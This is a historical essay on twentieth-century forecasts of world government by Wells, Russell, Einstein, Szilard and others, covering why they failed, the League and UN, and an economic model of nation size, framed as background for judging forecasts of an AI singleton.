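# Twentieth-century predictions of imminent world government, why they failed, and what they imply for forecasts of an AI singleton

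## What counts as world government, and how a forecast of it is scored

In *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World-State"), the German version of a 1950 essay, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted one of three outcomes by the end of the century: the human race would die out, a catastrophe would reduce the survivors to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of the most important weapons would rule a unified world. None of the three happened, as the British magazine UnHerd (2021) pointed out. Russell was blunter than most, but between 1901 and the end of the century several other well-known novelists, physicists, philosophers and historians also forecast that a single government would rule the world within decades.

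Some people who study artificial intelligence now expect advanced AI to put one agency in charge of the world. Critics can object that intelligent people have made similar predictions before and have always been wrong. The strength of that objection depends on what those people predicted. This is hard to establish because "world government" has several meanings, some so weak that the forecasts would count as true, and because many statements that now look like failed predictions were not predictions.

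### World government and the sovereign state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines its subject as all humankind united under one common political authority. This is too loose for judging forecasts, since almost any body with a worldwide remit has authority over something. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law quoted in the entry, set a stricter minimum in 1995. States must disarm completely and submit all their disputes to a third party that decides by law. There must also be a global legislature with the means to enforce its acts, and some form of central leadership. In 1946 Albert Einstein asked only for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. Bertrand Russell's test was simpler still. In a passage quoted in the BRS Quarterly, a journal about his work, he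 calls for a world government with a monopoly of "all the more serious weapons of war".

Most of the forecasters took "world government" to mean one political authority with the power to make and enforce law over all states, including a monopoly of major weapons. States could not keep nuclear arsenals of their own, though local police could still carry pistols.

Either an elected world parliament or an empire won by conquest would satisfy the definition. National governments could still run schools and hospitals. World federalists want this arrangement, in which the world government has limited powers and states control their internal affairs. In 2003 the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt called a world state inevitable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Wendt's state needs a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force, but it need not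 abolish national armies or have a single leader. It would meet the definition only if the common authority alone could order missile launches; if national commanders could order them, it would be an alliance.

Such a government would replace the sovereign state, which recognises no higher authority able to compel it. The standard formulation comes from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) treated sovereignty as supreme coercive authority over a territory and its people. He held that leagues between sovereigns were lawful, and profitable while they lasted, even though no human power stood above the members to restrain them through fear. This describes the League of Nations and the United Nations fairly well.

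### Why the League of Nations and the United Nations do not count

The League of Nations and the United Nations were both set up with the outward shape of a government, with a founding document, an assembly, a council and a court. But the powers their members gave them, in the Covenant of 1919 and the Charter of 1945, fall short of a government's.

| | League of Nations | United Nations |
| --- | --- | --- |
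| Reaching a decision | All members present must agree, with some exceptions (Article 5) | The General Assembly makes recommendations (Article 10); the Security Council needs nine votes of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can block (Article 27) |
| Armed force | The Council recommends what forces each member should contribute (Article 16) | Members make forces available under agreements that they must first ratify (Article 43) |
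| National armaments | Limits bind only after governments have adopted them (Article 8) | The Security Council draws up plans and submits them to members (Article 26) |
| Money | Members pay shares (Article 6) | Members pay shares, and can lose their Assembly vote if they fall two years behind (Articles 17 and 19) |

The League's strongest provision was Article 16. If a member went to war in breach of its promises, this counted as an act of war against all the others, and they undertook to cut off its trade and finance at once. But the members had to impose these sanctions themselves, and the Council could only recommend how many soldiers they should send. If the Council members who were not parties to a dispute failed to agree on a report about it, League members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary. Any member could leave on two years' notice. The English novelist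 H. G. Wells had campaigned during the First World War for a representative world congress. *World state futures* (Albert, Harste and colleagues, 2012) recounts his disappointment in 1920 at getting a league of states instead of a league of peoples.

The United Nations is harder to classify. Under Article 25 its members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and, if those prove inadequate, take military action. For a small state facing a united Council, this is fairly close to being under a government. For the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) it is nothing like that, because each can veto enforcement against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting only on measures for peaceful settlement. Because the UN cannot act against the states with the largest nuclear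 arsenals, it does not have a monopoly of major weapons. The Charter, whose first principle is the "sovereign equality" of the members, does not give it one.

Some writers use the term more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the League and the United Nations the two most ambitious efforts to institute "limited forms of world government". This is harmless as a loose description but would be useless for scoring forecasts, because anyone who forecast world government in 1901 would then have been right within twenty years.

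### Global governance, and the predominance of one state

The same problem arises on a larger scale with "global governance", a term that spread in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, defines it as the combination of human interactions that regulate action worldwide for the common good, including both informal arrangements and formal agreements. GDRC's *Our Global Neighborhood*, an extract from the 1995 report of an international commission, applies "governance" to a self-regulating stock exchange and to neighbours who jointly maintain a water pipe. At the global level, Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global Governance*, gives the examples of ozone depletion, financial crises and bans on certain weapons. States and other bodies manage all of these without a higher authority that makes and enforces rules as a state does.

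The global governance that exists today is not what these forecasters were predicting. Nearly all of them were worried about war between great powers, and global governance leaves great powers free to fight. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) puts global governance and proposals for a full world state under the same heading of world government. But it also explains why the two need separating, using Wendt's point that a system of governance cannot stop a great power that decides to use violence. The European Union, the most developed case of states pooling authority, could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war.

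Albert and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that a world state already partly exists. They see elements of one in the growth of international law and in institutions that take collectively binding decisions. They call this world statehood "inclusive", meaning that it overlaps with national states without displacing them and has no final rule for settling conflicts between the two. This may be good sociology, but it leaves out what Einstein and Russell considered the whole point of world government, a final rule backed by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has also shifted a little on this question. Its 2012 revision stated near the top that world government had arguably never existed, and its 2021 revision replaced that sentence with a report that some people think it already exists or is on the way.

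The predominance of one state also differs from world government. Supporters of a "Pax Americana" want the United States to keep order in the world. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* treats this as a rival to world government and cites Iraq as evidence that other states and peoples go on resisting. They can resist because they still have their own governments and, mostly, their own forces. Even a monopoly on the decisive weapon is not enough. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it made no law for the Soviet Union. Predominance would become world government if the leading state disarmed the others and legislated for them.

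### Singletons

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The idea of a singleton is much broader than world government. A world government is one kind, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would be another (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler, such as a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour one another, provided that it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. The idea is also more demanding in one respect, because a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world government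 that a civil war could break up would still be a world government while it lasted, but it would hardly have that power. The twentieth-century record therefore covers only one kind of singleton, mostly in forms that human politicians would have had to set up and run.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring an old forecast requires knowing whether it included a date, a condition, or a list of alternatives, and whether its author was actually making a prediction.

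The date is the easy part of a forecast to score. Russell's forecast expired at the end of the twentieth century. Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 called a federation of peoples the "inevitable outcome" of human history, set no deadline, so the more than two centuries since then have not refuted him. Delay cannot refute Bostrom's hypothesis either, since it says only that intelligent life from Earth will "eventually" form a singleton. Many other forecasts give vague deadlines, such as "within a generation". The fair way to score these is to allow the longest period the wording permits, and to count a miss only if the forecast has not come true by then.

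Conditional forecasts need more care, because a condition often does not excuse a failed forecast, even when it seems to. The forecast "if war is to be avoided, there will be a world government" is false only if there is neither war nor world government. The same is true of "either world government or war", so the two forecasts are either both right or both wrong. By contrast, "if the great powers disarm, a world government will follow within ten years" counts as neither a hit nor a miss, because the great powers have not disarmed and the forecast remains untested.

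Russell made a conditional claim about world government in his autobiography, in a passage that the collection *Bertrand Russell Quotes* reproduces. He wrote that if mankind is to survive, the power to make scientific war will have to be concentrated in a supreme state, and he called whether that would happen in time "the supreme question". He was claiming that survival requires such a state, without predicting that one would form. Each decade that mankind survives without a world government is some evidence against the claim but cannot refute it, since a defender can always answer that mankind has been lucky so far.

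An either-or forecast is a prediction that one of a short list of outcomes must happen, usually with no indication of how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 privately gave ruin a 60% chance and world government 40%. He thought world government would probably not come, so it would be odd to fault him for its absence. His mistake was to leave 0% for everything else. A failed either-or forecast therefore counts heavily against the forecaster's list as a whole, but much less against any one item on it.

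Scoring a forecast of world government requires separating what a writer predicted from what the writer advocated. A speaker who said in 1947, "We shall have world government by 1975," was wrong by the first day of 1976. But "We must have world government" is a claim about what people ought to do, or what safety demands, and a speaker could make it while thinking the chances were slim. Hans Morgenthau, one of the leading American theorists of international politics, held this combination of views. Albert and colleagues describe his textbook *Politics Among Nations* as a candid argument for a world state, yet he called such a state unattainable "in the world in our time". He therefore doesn't belong among the failed forecasters, since he expected no world government and none came.

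Advocates of world government also make predictions, partly because a cause that is bound to win attracts more support than one that probably won't. Where a text both advocates and predicts, only the sentences about what will happen should count as forecasts. Fiction should mostly be excluded. In Tennyson's "Locksley Hall", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1837, the speaker foresees "the Parliament of man, the Federation of the world". President Truman carried the lines in his wallet, but they describe a character's vision and give no date. A novel set under a world government is evidence of what its author expected only if he made the same claim elsewhere in his own voice, as Wells did.

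### The arguments behind the forecasts

A score shows that a forecast failed but not why, and the reasons it failed may or may not apply to AI. The forecasters relied on five main arguments.

The argument from transport is that faster travel will enlarge the territory one government can run until it covers the planet. It starts from the kind of history found in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901), which explains nearly all the broad features of the nineteenth century by the steam railway. The argument from consent through fear is that the atomic bomb would frighten states into handing their major weapons to a common authority. The argument from imposition is that one power would force a world government on the rest while it alone had the bomb. The argument from the avoidance of ruin is that world government and catastrophe are the only possible outcomes, so world government must come if catastrophe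 does not. The argument from long-run history is that the number of polities (politically independent units of any size, from a self-governing village to an empire) has been falling for thousands of years and will end at one.

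## H. G. Wells's argument that faster transport would enlarge the state until it covered the world

Wells was 35 and best known for his scientific romances when he published *Anticipations*, which he meant as a serious forecast of the hundred years after 1901. In a footnote, he listed the few sober predictions he knew of and explained why he left out novels. He wrote that a story has to be concrete and cannot leave alternatives open, and that its form carries "something of disavowal". He derived the book's forecast of a world-state from the speed of travel.

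### From market towns to the world-state

Wells began with English country towns, which were eight to fifteen miles apart because farmers relying on horses had to reach a market, do their business and get home in daylight. He reasoned similarly that few people will travel more than an hour each way to work, so a city's radius is roughly the distance they can cover in an hour. That distance was four miles on foot and six to eight by horse. Trains averaging thirty miles an hour would extend the radius to thirty miles, and Wells expected it to pass a hundred by 2000. A Londoner might then live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

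Wells put the principle most plainly in a talk to the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, which he printed as an appendix to *Mankind in the Making* (1903). He argued that the distance an average person can travel in an hour limits the size of a community whose members deal with one another daily, so boundaries drawn in the age of the horse were too small. He lived on the edge of Sandgate, a small town on the Kent coast. Four neighbouring authorities there could not agree on a tram scheme, and Sandgate proposed to build a power station for sixteen hundred people. Wells wanted a single authority for the whole Thames valley, Sussex, Surrey and the east coast as far as the Wash.

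This is a good argument about local government, but it falls far short of supporting a world-state. In the same talk Wells doubted that the average hour's journey would ever be much longer than sixty or seventy miles, and said that the new community would have a maximum radius of a hundred miles. A circle that size covers about 31,000 square miles, so the world's land would contain about 1,800 such areas. He even thought that the best administrative areas of the year 2000 would stay the same size for centuries afterwards. The daily journey therefore supports only a few large regions in each country. Wells extended the argument to larger units mostly by analogy, remarking that the question of areas had "its Imperial as well as its local side".

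Wells's argument for a world-state needed further premises, which he supplied in a chapter of *Anticipations* called "The Larger Synthesis". He wrote that a world-state already existed in the economic sense, because everyone bought and sold in the same markets, and when bread was short Indians starved before the English went without. He counted five movements to join related peoples into larger units, including British imperialism, pan-Germanism and pan-Slavism, and he expected any that did not merge by negotiation to fight for predominance. He also thought that science and machinery were creating a new class of educated people, such as engineers and doctors, who would come to care more for their common work than for their national governments.

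Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The speed of travel and messages limits the area that people can run as one unit.
2. That speed is rising and will go on rising.
3. States that took shape when travel was slow are therefore too small, and larger ones will beat them in trade or in war.
4. Small states will merge or be absorbed until one state covers the world.

Wells compared the process to a net that would keep tightening around a crowd even if the people inside it plotted and fought.

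### What Wells expected by 2000

Wells wrote that the world-state would come "probably only after a second century has passed", which means around 2100. For the twentieth century he forecast an intermediate stage, in which most of the world would belong to three great unions.

Wells expected the strongest of these enlarged states to be a federation of white English-speaking peoples, centred on the cities between Chicago and the Atlantic. It would have a federal government, a common fleet and at least a hundred million educated citizens, and would dominate or administer most of the non-white British Empire, the rest of the Americas, much of the Pacific and the larger part of black Africa. Wells thought this union probable, partly because he expected the United States to take over Britain's lead in trade and sea power within two or three decades, which would test how far the colonies' loyalty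 depended on the British fleet.

The change in sea power came at about the time Wells predicted. Britain conceded naval parity to the United States in a 1922 treaty, and by 1945 the American fleet was far larger. The two countries became close allies, but they did not form the federation he expected.

Wells's predictions about Europe were more accurate. He expected a series of wars to shatter or weaken the German Empire, and a republican union, with French as its leading language, to follow. He also thought the urban region around the Rhine, then divided among six states, would have to become one economy within fifty years. In April 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, signed a treaty to pool their coal and steel. Wells thought a federal Europe might "perhaps" be a reality at the start of the twenty-first century. The European Union is perhaps half of what he described,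 since it has a common market, a parliament and a court, but its members keep their own armies and can leave, as Britain did. The third union he predicted, in East Asia, does not exist.

He expected the real power to lie outside all these governments, in what he called the New Republic. This would start as a loose movement of capable and sometimes wealthy men who ignored ordinary politics. They would work through business trusts, universities, publishers and reformed armed services until the movement began "behaving like a State". He supposed that the New Republic would be "pretty freely controlling the general affairs of humanity" before the century ended.

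Wells wrote that this state would discourage births among people it judged inefficient and kill those it considered unfit for a free life. He wrote that the "swarms" of people who failed to meet its needs, most of them not white, "will have to go". The book treats the peoples outside Europe and North America, apart from the Japanese and Chinese, mainly as populations for others to administer, and it hardly occurred to Wells that they might found states.

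No New Republic appeared. The educated class grew enormously, as Wells predicted, but its members kept working for their own countries. In October 1914, two months into the First World War, 93 prominent German scientists, scholars and artists signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium.

*Anticipations* predicted a world-state by about 2100, so that prediction cannot yet be called wrong. Its predictions of an English-speaking federation, an East Asian union and the New Republic by 2000 failed, while its prediction for Europe came partly true.

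### The later versions

In his later books Wells brought the world-state much closer, and he stopped expecting transport to produce it unaided.

In the novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release atomic energy, and the great powers then drop atomic bombs on one another from aeroplanes. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago in Switzerland and set up a world republic. They give up separate sovereignty because their weapons have made it too dangerous, whether or not their states are too small for modern travel. Wells invented the plot and its timetable, and he explained in a 1921 preface that he had put the war off until 1956 partly to give the chemists time to make their discovery. But he did believe that modern war made a common authority necessary, and this belief was behind his own wartime campaign for a world congress.

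Wells gave transport a different role in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), which he wrote as a history book from the future. In the book, private capitalism and national sovereignty fail to adapt to machinery, a world war lasts from 1940 to 1950, and a pestilence destroys most of the old states. In 1965 the Transport Union, which began as a loose association of the surviving aeroplane and shipping operators, organises a conference of scientists and technicians at Basra, in Iraq. After a second Basra conference in 1978, the technicians take over the government of the world and suppress the resistance.

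In 1901 Wells argued that fast travel would make large states more convenient than small ones. In his 1933 account, it gives power to a small group because they own the only working transport network in a ruined world. This second mechanism requires the ruin to come first. Wells predicted the start of the war almost exactly, but the governments that fought it kept their authority and their control of aviation. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, which they drew up in 1944 to regulate civil flying, recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory.

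The Basra conferences and their dates belong to the story and should not count as forecasts. But Wells also argued in his own voice that sovereign states could not cope with modern machinery, in *The New World Order*, which appeared in January 1940 and was reprinted twice that month. The book has chapters on socialism, federation and the rights of man. It is less certain in tone than his writing of 1901, and its subtitle begins with the words "whether it is attainable". Wells wrote that the new order would arrive step by step, in some places before others, with no single day marking its start.

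This was Wells's most cautious version of the argument. It is very hard to judge whether it came true, because it has no deadline and an admirer could count the United Nations or the European Union as a step toward a world state, even though neither can make a great power disarm.

### Good on machines, poor on states

Wells's record elsewhere in *Anticipations* was very good. In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired US federal analyst, checked dozens of the book's predictions for the magazine *The Futurist*. *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that he found about 80 percent at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". Wells foresaw that most people would travel in their own road vehicles while railways carried heavy freight, that cities would spread over whole regions, and that machines would dominate war. But he predicted that greater New York would have 40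 million people, and in 2007 it had 19 million. He also apparently didn't foresee that women would go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Wells wrote in continuous prose, so Crabtree had to decide what counted as one prediction, and he marked generously. He treated the European Union as more or less the federal Europe that Wells had in mind. He also judged the political map of 2000 strikingly similar to the one in the book, which is hard to accept because the largest of the three unions never formed. The overall score is evidence that Wells was a good observer of technology, but it tells us little about whether his method for predicting the size of states from technology was sound.

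Flying is the best test of that method. In *Predicting Future War*, Zenko counts among Wells's best forecasts his claim that a successful aeroplane would "very probably" fly before 1950. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. But Wells also wrote that flying would never seriously change transport, and he gave the subject only a footnote. His case for larger states assumed speeds of about a hundred miles an hour on land and fifty by ship. By 2000 airliners carried passengers at more than five hundred miles an hour, and messages crossed the world in under a second.

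Transport became much faster than Wells's argument required. If its speed determined the size of states, the states of 2000 should have been even larger than he forecast. Instead, most were smaller than the empires of 1901, and there were far more of them.

### The number of states went up

The world had 76 independent countries at the end of the Second World War, and the United Nations had 191 members in 2005, according to The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005). More than half of those members had fewer people than Massachusetts. Montenegro and South Sudan have since joined, bringing the total to 193.

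Wells had some excuse, because the trend in 1901 ran his way. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 countries in 1830 and 54 in 1914. Those were the decades of the railway, the steamship and the telegraph. Italy and Germany each unified out of many smaller states, while European empires absorbed much of Africa and Asia. Someone who looked at that record and at the railway map could reasonably think that one explained the other. (The idea of a much longer decline, over thousands of years, came from other writers.)

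Decolonisation reversed the trend. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, and seventeen African countries followed in 1960 alone. By the late 1970s the British, French and Portuguese empires had mostly gone. More new states appeared at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union split into fifteen and Yugoslavia broke up. None of these places had become harder to reach. Britain could send troops or instructions to Delhi far faster in 1947 than in 1857, when it put down a large rebellion there.

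More of the governed had come to want a state of their own and could now organise to get one. Better transport and communications probably helped them. The Indian National Congress, which led the campaign against British rule, could bring delegates together from across the subcontinent because the British had built railways and spread a common language among educated Indians. Wells treated communications as a tool for governing larger areas, but the people being governed can also use railways and newspapers to remove their rulers.

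Wells foresaw nationalism, at least in Europe. He predicted language leagues, newly invented national costumes, and small nations that insisted on their right to "sit down firmly in the middle of the high-road". He thought they could cause delay and bloodshed, but he assumed that they would lose.

### The Alesina and Spolaore model

Nationalism explains why people wanted small states, but not how those states could afford to exist. If large units were much more efficient, the new countries should have paid heavily for independence and perhaps given it up. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) offers an explanation of why many did not, treating a country's size as a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but its population is more varied, so more people live under policies they dislike.

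The simplest version of the model puts the world's population evenly along a line of length 1. The total population is also set at 1, so that a total is the same thing as an average per person. The model uses four symbols:

- *N* is the number of countries, all of equal size.
- *g* is the benefit a person gets from a government that suits them perfectly.
- *a* is the rate at which this benefit shrinks as the person's distance from the government grows.
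- *k* is the cost of running one government, whatever the size of the country.

Each country is a stretch of line 1/*N* long with its government in the middle. The people at its edges are 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average person is half as far away, at 1/(4*N*). The average loss from distance is therefore *ga*/(4*N*). Running *N* governments costs *kN*. The total cost is

*ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*

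The first part falls as the number of countries rises, and the second part grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k* = *ga*/(4*N*²), so the efficient number of countries is

*N* = √(*ga*/(4*k*))

Suppose *g* is 200, *a* is 2 and *k* is 1. Then *ga* is 400, and the efficient number of countries is √100, or ten.

| Countries | Loss from distance | Cost of governments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
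| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

In this example, a single world government is very cheap to run, but it is by far the worst choice because most people live a long way from it.

In the model, Wells's argument can be read as a claim that faster transport lowers *a*. A lower *a* does mean fewer countries, but the effect is weaker than he supposed. Because of the square root in the formula, cutting *a* to a quarter only halves the number of countries, from ten to five. One country becomes cheaper than two only when *ga* is less than 8*k*. With these numbers, *a* would have to fall from 2 to below 0.04, a fiftyfold drop.

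The more serious problem is that "distance" includes both mileage, which trains and telephones do reduce, and disagreement over what the government should do, such as which language its schools should use and whose religion it should favour. Being able to fly from London to Delhi in about nine hours does not make Indians prefer a government in London. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022), a review of this literature, describes the central trade-off as one between economies of scale in public services and differences in what people want from policy.

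### Why cheap transport can multiply states

The formula leaves out trade, which was one of Wells's main reasons for expecting a world-state. He thought a single world market made separate states obsolete. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg start from the same premise in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

Better transport can increase the number of states that can survive, because cheap shipping makes it easier for small states to trade with the rest of the world. When tariffs and other barriers are high, a firm can sell mainly inside its own country. A large country then tends to be richer because its market is larger, and a region that breaks away loses most of its customers. When trade is open, a firm can sell to the whole world from a country of any size, so the region can leave and keep its customers. Singapore, a single city that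 separated from Malaysia in 1965, became rich by trading with other countries. Alesina and Spolaore say in *What’s Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* that the link between economic integration and political disintegration was central to their work with Wacziarg.

Some evidence for this goes beyond individual cases. Alesina and colleagues tested and found support for two implications of their model: that the economic advantage of being a large country depends on how open trade is, and that the trade regime has influenced when new states form and regions secede.

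A simple rule that more trade means more states cannot explain the nineteenth century, when trade grew quickly and the number of countries fell by more than half. In a 2018 revision of their paper, Gancia and colleagues argue that the effect changes direction. Borders hinder trade, and early in globalisation governments remove them by making countries bigger. Later it becomes cheaper to keep the countries and lower the barriers between them through international unions, so countries can be small again. If this is right, Wells described the first stage accurately and assumed that it would continue. It would also explain why his forecast for Europe was half right. The European Union gave its members most of the economic unity he expected without making them one state.

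Voting also affects the number of countries. A review of *The Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore's 2003 book) points out that people at the edge of a country are twice as far from the government as the average person but pay the same price for its services. In the example with ten countries, someone at the edge bears a cost of *ga*/(2*N*) + *kN*, which is lowest at about fourteen countries. If such people can vote to leave, the world is likely to end up with more countries than is efficient. The working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* adds that suitable redistribution could prevent this, presumably by paying people at the edges to stay. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratisation leads to secessions.

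Two of Wells's mistakes are connected. He expected parliamentary democracy to fail under the strain of modern war, and his New Republic did not need the consent of distant populations. A government that can ignore those populations has much less reason to grant them independence. If democracy had collapsed as he predicted, the empires of 1901 might have lasted much longer, and his three great unions would have been easier to build.

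## The physicists' argument that fear of the atomic bomb would make states consent

On 12 August 1945, six days after an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, told radio listeners that the bomb might be "the good news of damnation", a phrase he took from the French writer Léon Bloy. Hutchins's argument was that fear of the bomb might make people build a world society at once instead of in five hundred years, just as fear of hell had made people Christians. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he wanted world institutions stronger than the UN Charter, whose drafters had not known what atomic energy could do.

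Wells argued in 1901 that machinery would slowly make small states inconvenient, whereas Hutchins thought a single weapon could make all sovereign states intolerable within a few years. Over the next five years, several physicists whose work had led to the bomb made Hutchins's argument in detail.

### The premises, and which of them proved true

The argument has four premises:

1. No country can keep the bomb to itself.
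2. There is no defence against it.
3. Sovereign states will sooner or later fight one another, and will use it when they do.
4. Governments will see this, and fear will make them hand their major weapons to a common authority.

The physicists were right that the bomb could not stay secret. In June 1945 the Committee on Political and Social Problems, a group of scientists in the American bomb project, warned the government that other countries could repeat the work within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, later the best-known critic of world government, agreed with the scientists, explaining in *The Atomic Issue* (1945) that the principles had been public for decades and only a fraction of the procedure was secret. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its spies had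 saved it some time, but Britain, France and China also had bombs by 1964.

They were right about defence too. No country has since built a system that could protect its cities from a large missile attack.

The claim that sovereign states will fight is harder to score. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of his 1945 Atlantic Monthly interview, Einstein called war inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist, but added that he was not trying to say when it would come. Without a date, the claim can't be refuted. States have kept fighting. China fought the United States in Korea, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so the inference that war would mean atomic war has failed so far, probably in large part because of deterrence.

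The last premise was false. Governments did become frightened, and several of them responded by building bombs of their own.

In this premise the physicists conflated a government's fear of the bomb with its fear of the other governments that would sit in a common authority. Suppose a Soviet leader in 1946 thought an arms race carried a 20% chance of atomic war, while joining a world government with a Western majority carried a 50% chance of losing power. If he rated the harm of war at 200 and the harm of losing power at 100, the expected harm would be 40 from the arms race and 50 from joining, so he would stay out. Describing atomic war more vividly would raise only the first number, which would have to increase by more than a quarter to change his mind. Nothing the physicists told the American public was likely to lower the second.

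Einstein partly saw the weakness in this argument. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), his second *Atlantic* article, he wrote that the United States might be hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into accepting international control, but that fear only increased the antagonism. He also complained that the American public had heard the warnings for two years and had largely put them out of its mind.

### Einstein's proposals and his forecast

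In 1945 Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union commit all their military strength to a world government, and that the United States give it the secret of the bomb. One American, one Briton and one Russian would negotiate the constitution, because he thought six or seven people would probably fail. The Soviet Union would write the first draft, which he hoped would reduce its distrust. Smaller countries could then join or stay out. The new government would have power over all military matters and could intervene in a country where a minority was oppressing the majority. Einstein exempted the Soviet Union from such intervention because he thought its internal conditions did not threaten peace.

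According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, other scientists disliked Einstein's repeated use of the word "secret" in the interview, because they had been trying to convince the public that there was no lasting secret. Einstein did say that the United States would not have the secret for very long.

By October 1947 Einstein had given up on his idea of having three men draft a constitution. In an open letter to the UN General Assembly, which The Mahurangi Magazine reprints as *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), he proposed that the Assembly have authority over the Security Council, that voters elect its delegates directly, and that it stay in session throughout the transition to world government. If the Soviet Union and its allies still refused to join after a sincere effort to persuade them, he wanted the other countries to go ahead without them. This partial world government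 would have to include at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas and remain open to everyone else.

The Atlantic article that followed in November had more detail. Member states would pool their armies, keep only local police, and station the troops in mixed units away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments. No member could leave, which Einstein admitted made civil war possible. The partial government would have no military secrets and would let Soviet observers into every session.

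A partial world government would have fallen short of what most of the forecasters meant by world government, since the Soviet Union would have kept its army and would soon have had the bomb. Einstein said a partial government must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world. But it would have had a combined army and most of the world's industry, with the Soviet Union as the one great power excluded, so to Moscow it would have looked very much like an alliance.

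Four prominent Soviet scientists, including the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe, answered Einstein in a Moscow magazine that November. They argued that "world government" was a slogan for the expansion of capitalist monopolies, and that the Soviet people had not won their independence from foreign capital in order to give it up. Einstein replied early in 1948 that the four passionately opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it just as passionately between states, and that they should not blame every evil on capitalism. They disagreed mainly about who would run a world government, and Einstein could not settle that by pointing to the power of the bomb, which both sides accepted.

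Einstein had little success with either the West or the Soviet Union. Green (2003), in the introduction to *Albert Einstein*, an anthology of Einstein's political writing, says Western rulers tended to see world government as a communist plot, while the Soviet Union saw it as a front for Western imperialism.

Most of this was advocacy, but Einstein did make a forecast. In 1945 he said that if states did not set up a world government by agreement, war would produce a more dangerous one by leaving one power dominating the rest. In 1947 he wrote that world government was "certain to come in time" and that the open question was how much harm would be done in getting there. He never gave a date, so the forecast is still open. It is also almost impossible to prove wrong, since he counted conquest as well as agreement.

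### Szilard's one chance in ten

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, said in a speech in Cincinnati in January 1947 that most physicists thought only a miracle could bring lasting peace without another war (Szilard 1947). He quoted Enrico Fermi's definition of a miracle as an event with a probability of less than ten percent. Szilard himself put the chance of finding the right road, and moving along it fast enough to escape catastrophe, at one in ten.

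He thought people could easily agree that permanent peace required a world government, but that getting there in time would be hard. He doubted that the usual proposal, a limited government for security, would achieve it. The United Nations would have no force able to compel the United States or the Soviet Union short of war, so any agreement would last only while both of them wanted it to. To change what they wanted, he outlined seven world agencies with a combined budget of about $20 billion a year. They would ship American farm products to Europe, build consumer industries there and in the Soviet Union, buy raw materials during slumps, and pay for students to study and settle abroad. People whose lives depended on these agencies might come to feel loyal to them, and in "one or two generations" the agencies might turn into a genuine world government.

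Szilard wanted the United States to contribute ten percent of its national income, or about $15 billion a year. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for western Europe that began in 1948, cost about $13 billion over four years. A Cincinnati newspaper owned by Republican senator Robert Taft's family commented, reasonably, that a country that opposed punishment for breaking atomic controls was unlikely to accept a world economic scheme funded mainly by the United States.

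Szilard's speech sets a loose deadline of two generations from 1947. At thirty years per generation, it passed in 2007 without a world government. But Szilard did not confidently predict one. Taken literally, his odds gave at most a 10% chance of a successful escape and at least a 90% chance of disaster. He overestimated the chance of disaster and did not allow for a long armed peace.

### The Emergency Committee and *One World or None*

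Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946, mainly to raise money for public education. Four of its eight members had worked directly on the bomb. In its fund-raising statement, the committee said that bombs would become cheap and plentiful, that other nations could rediscover the methods, that no military defence was likely, and that atomic war would destroy civilisation. It concluded that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and eventually the abolition of war. The statement includes the first two premises of the argument and a conditional version of the third, but no claim that governments would adopt the solution.

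The committee's vice-chairman was Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had worked on separating uranium for the bomb. In his January 1946 magazine article "I'm a Frightened Man", he told readers that he was writing to frighten them. By 1949 he wanted the Atlantic democracies to form a union first, a retreat from the idea that the bomb would lead all states to join together. He made appeals and warnings, but doesn't seem to have set a date for world government.

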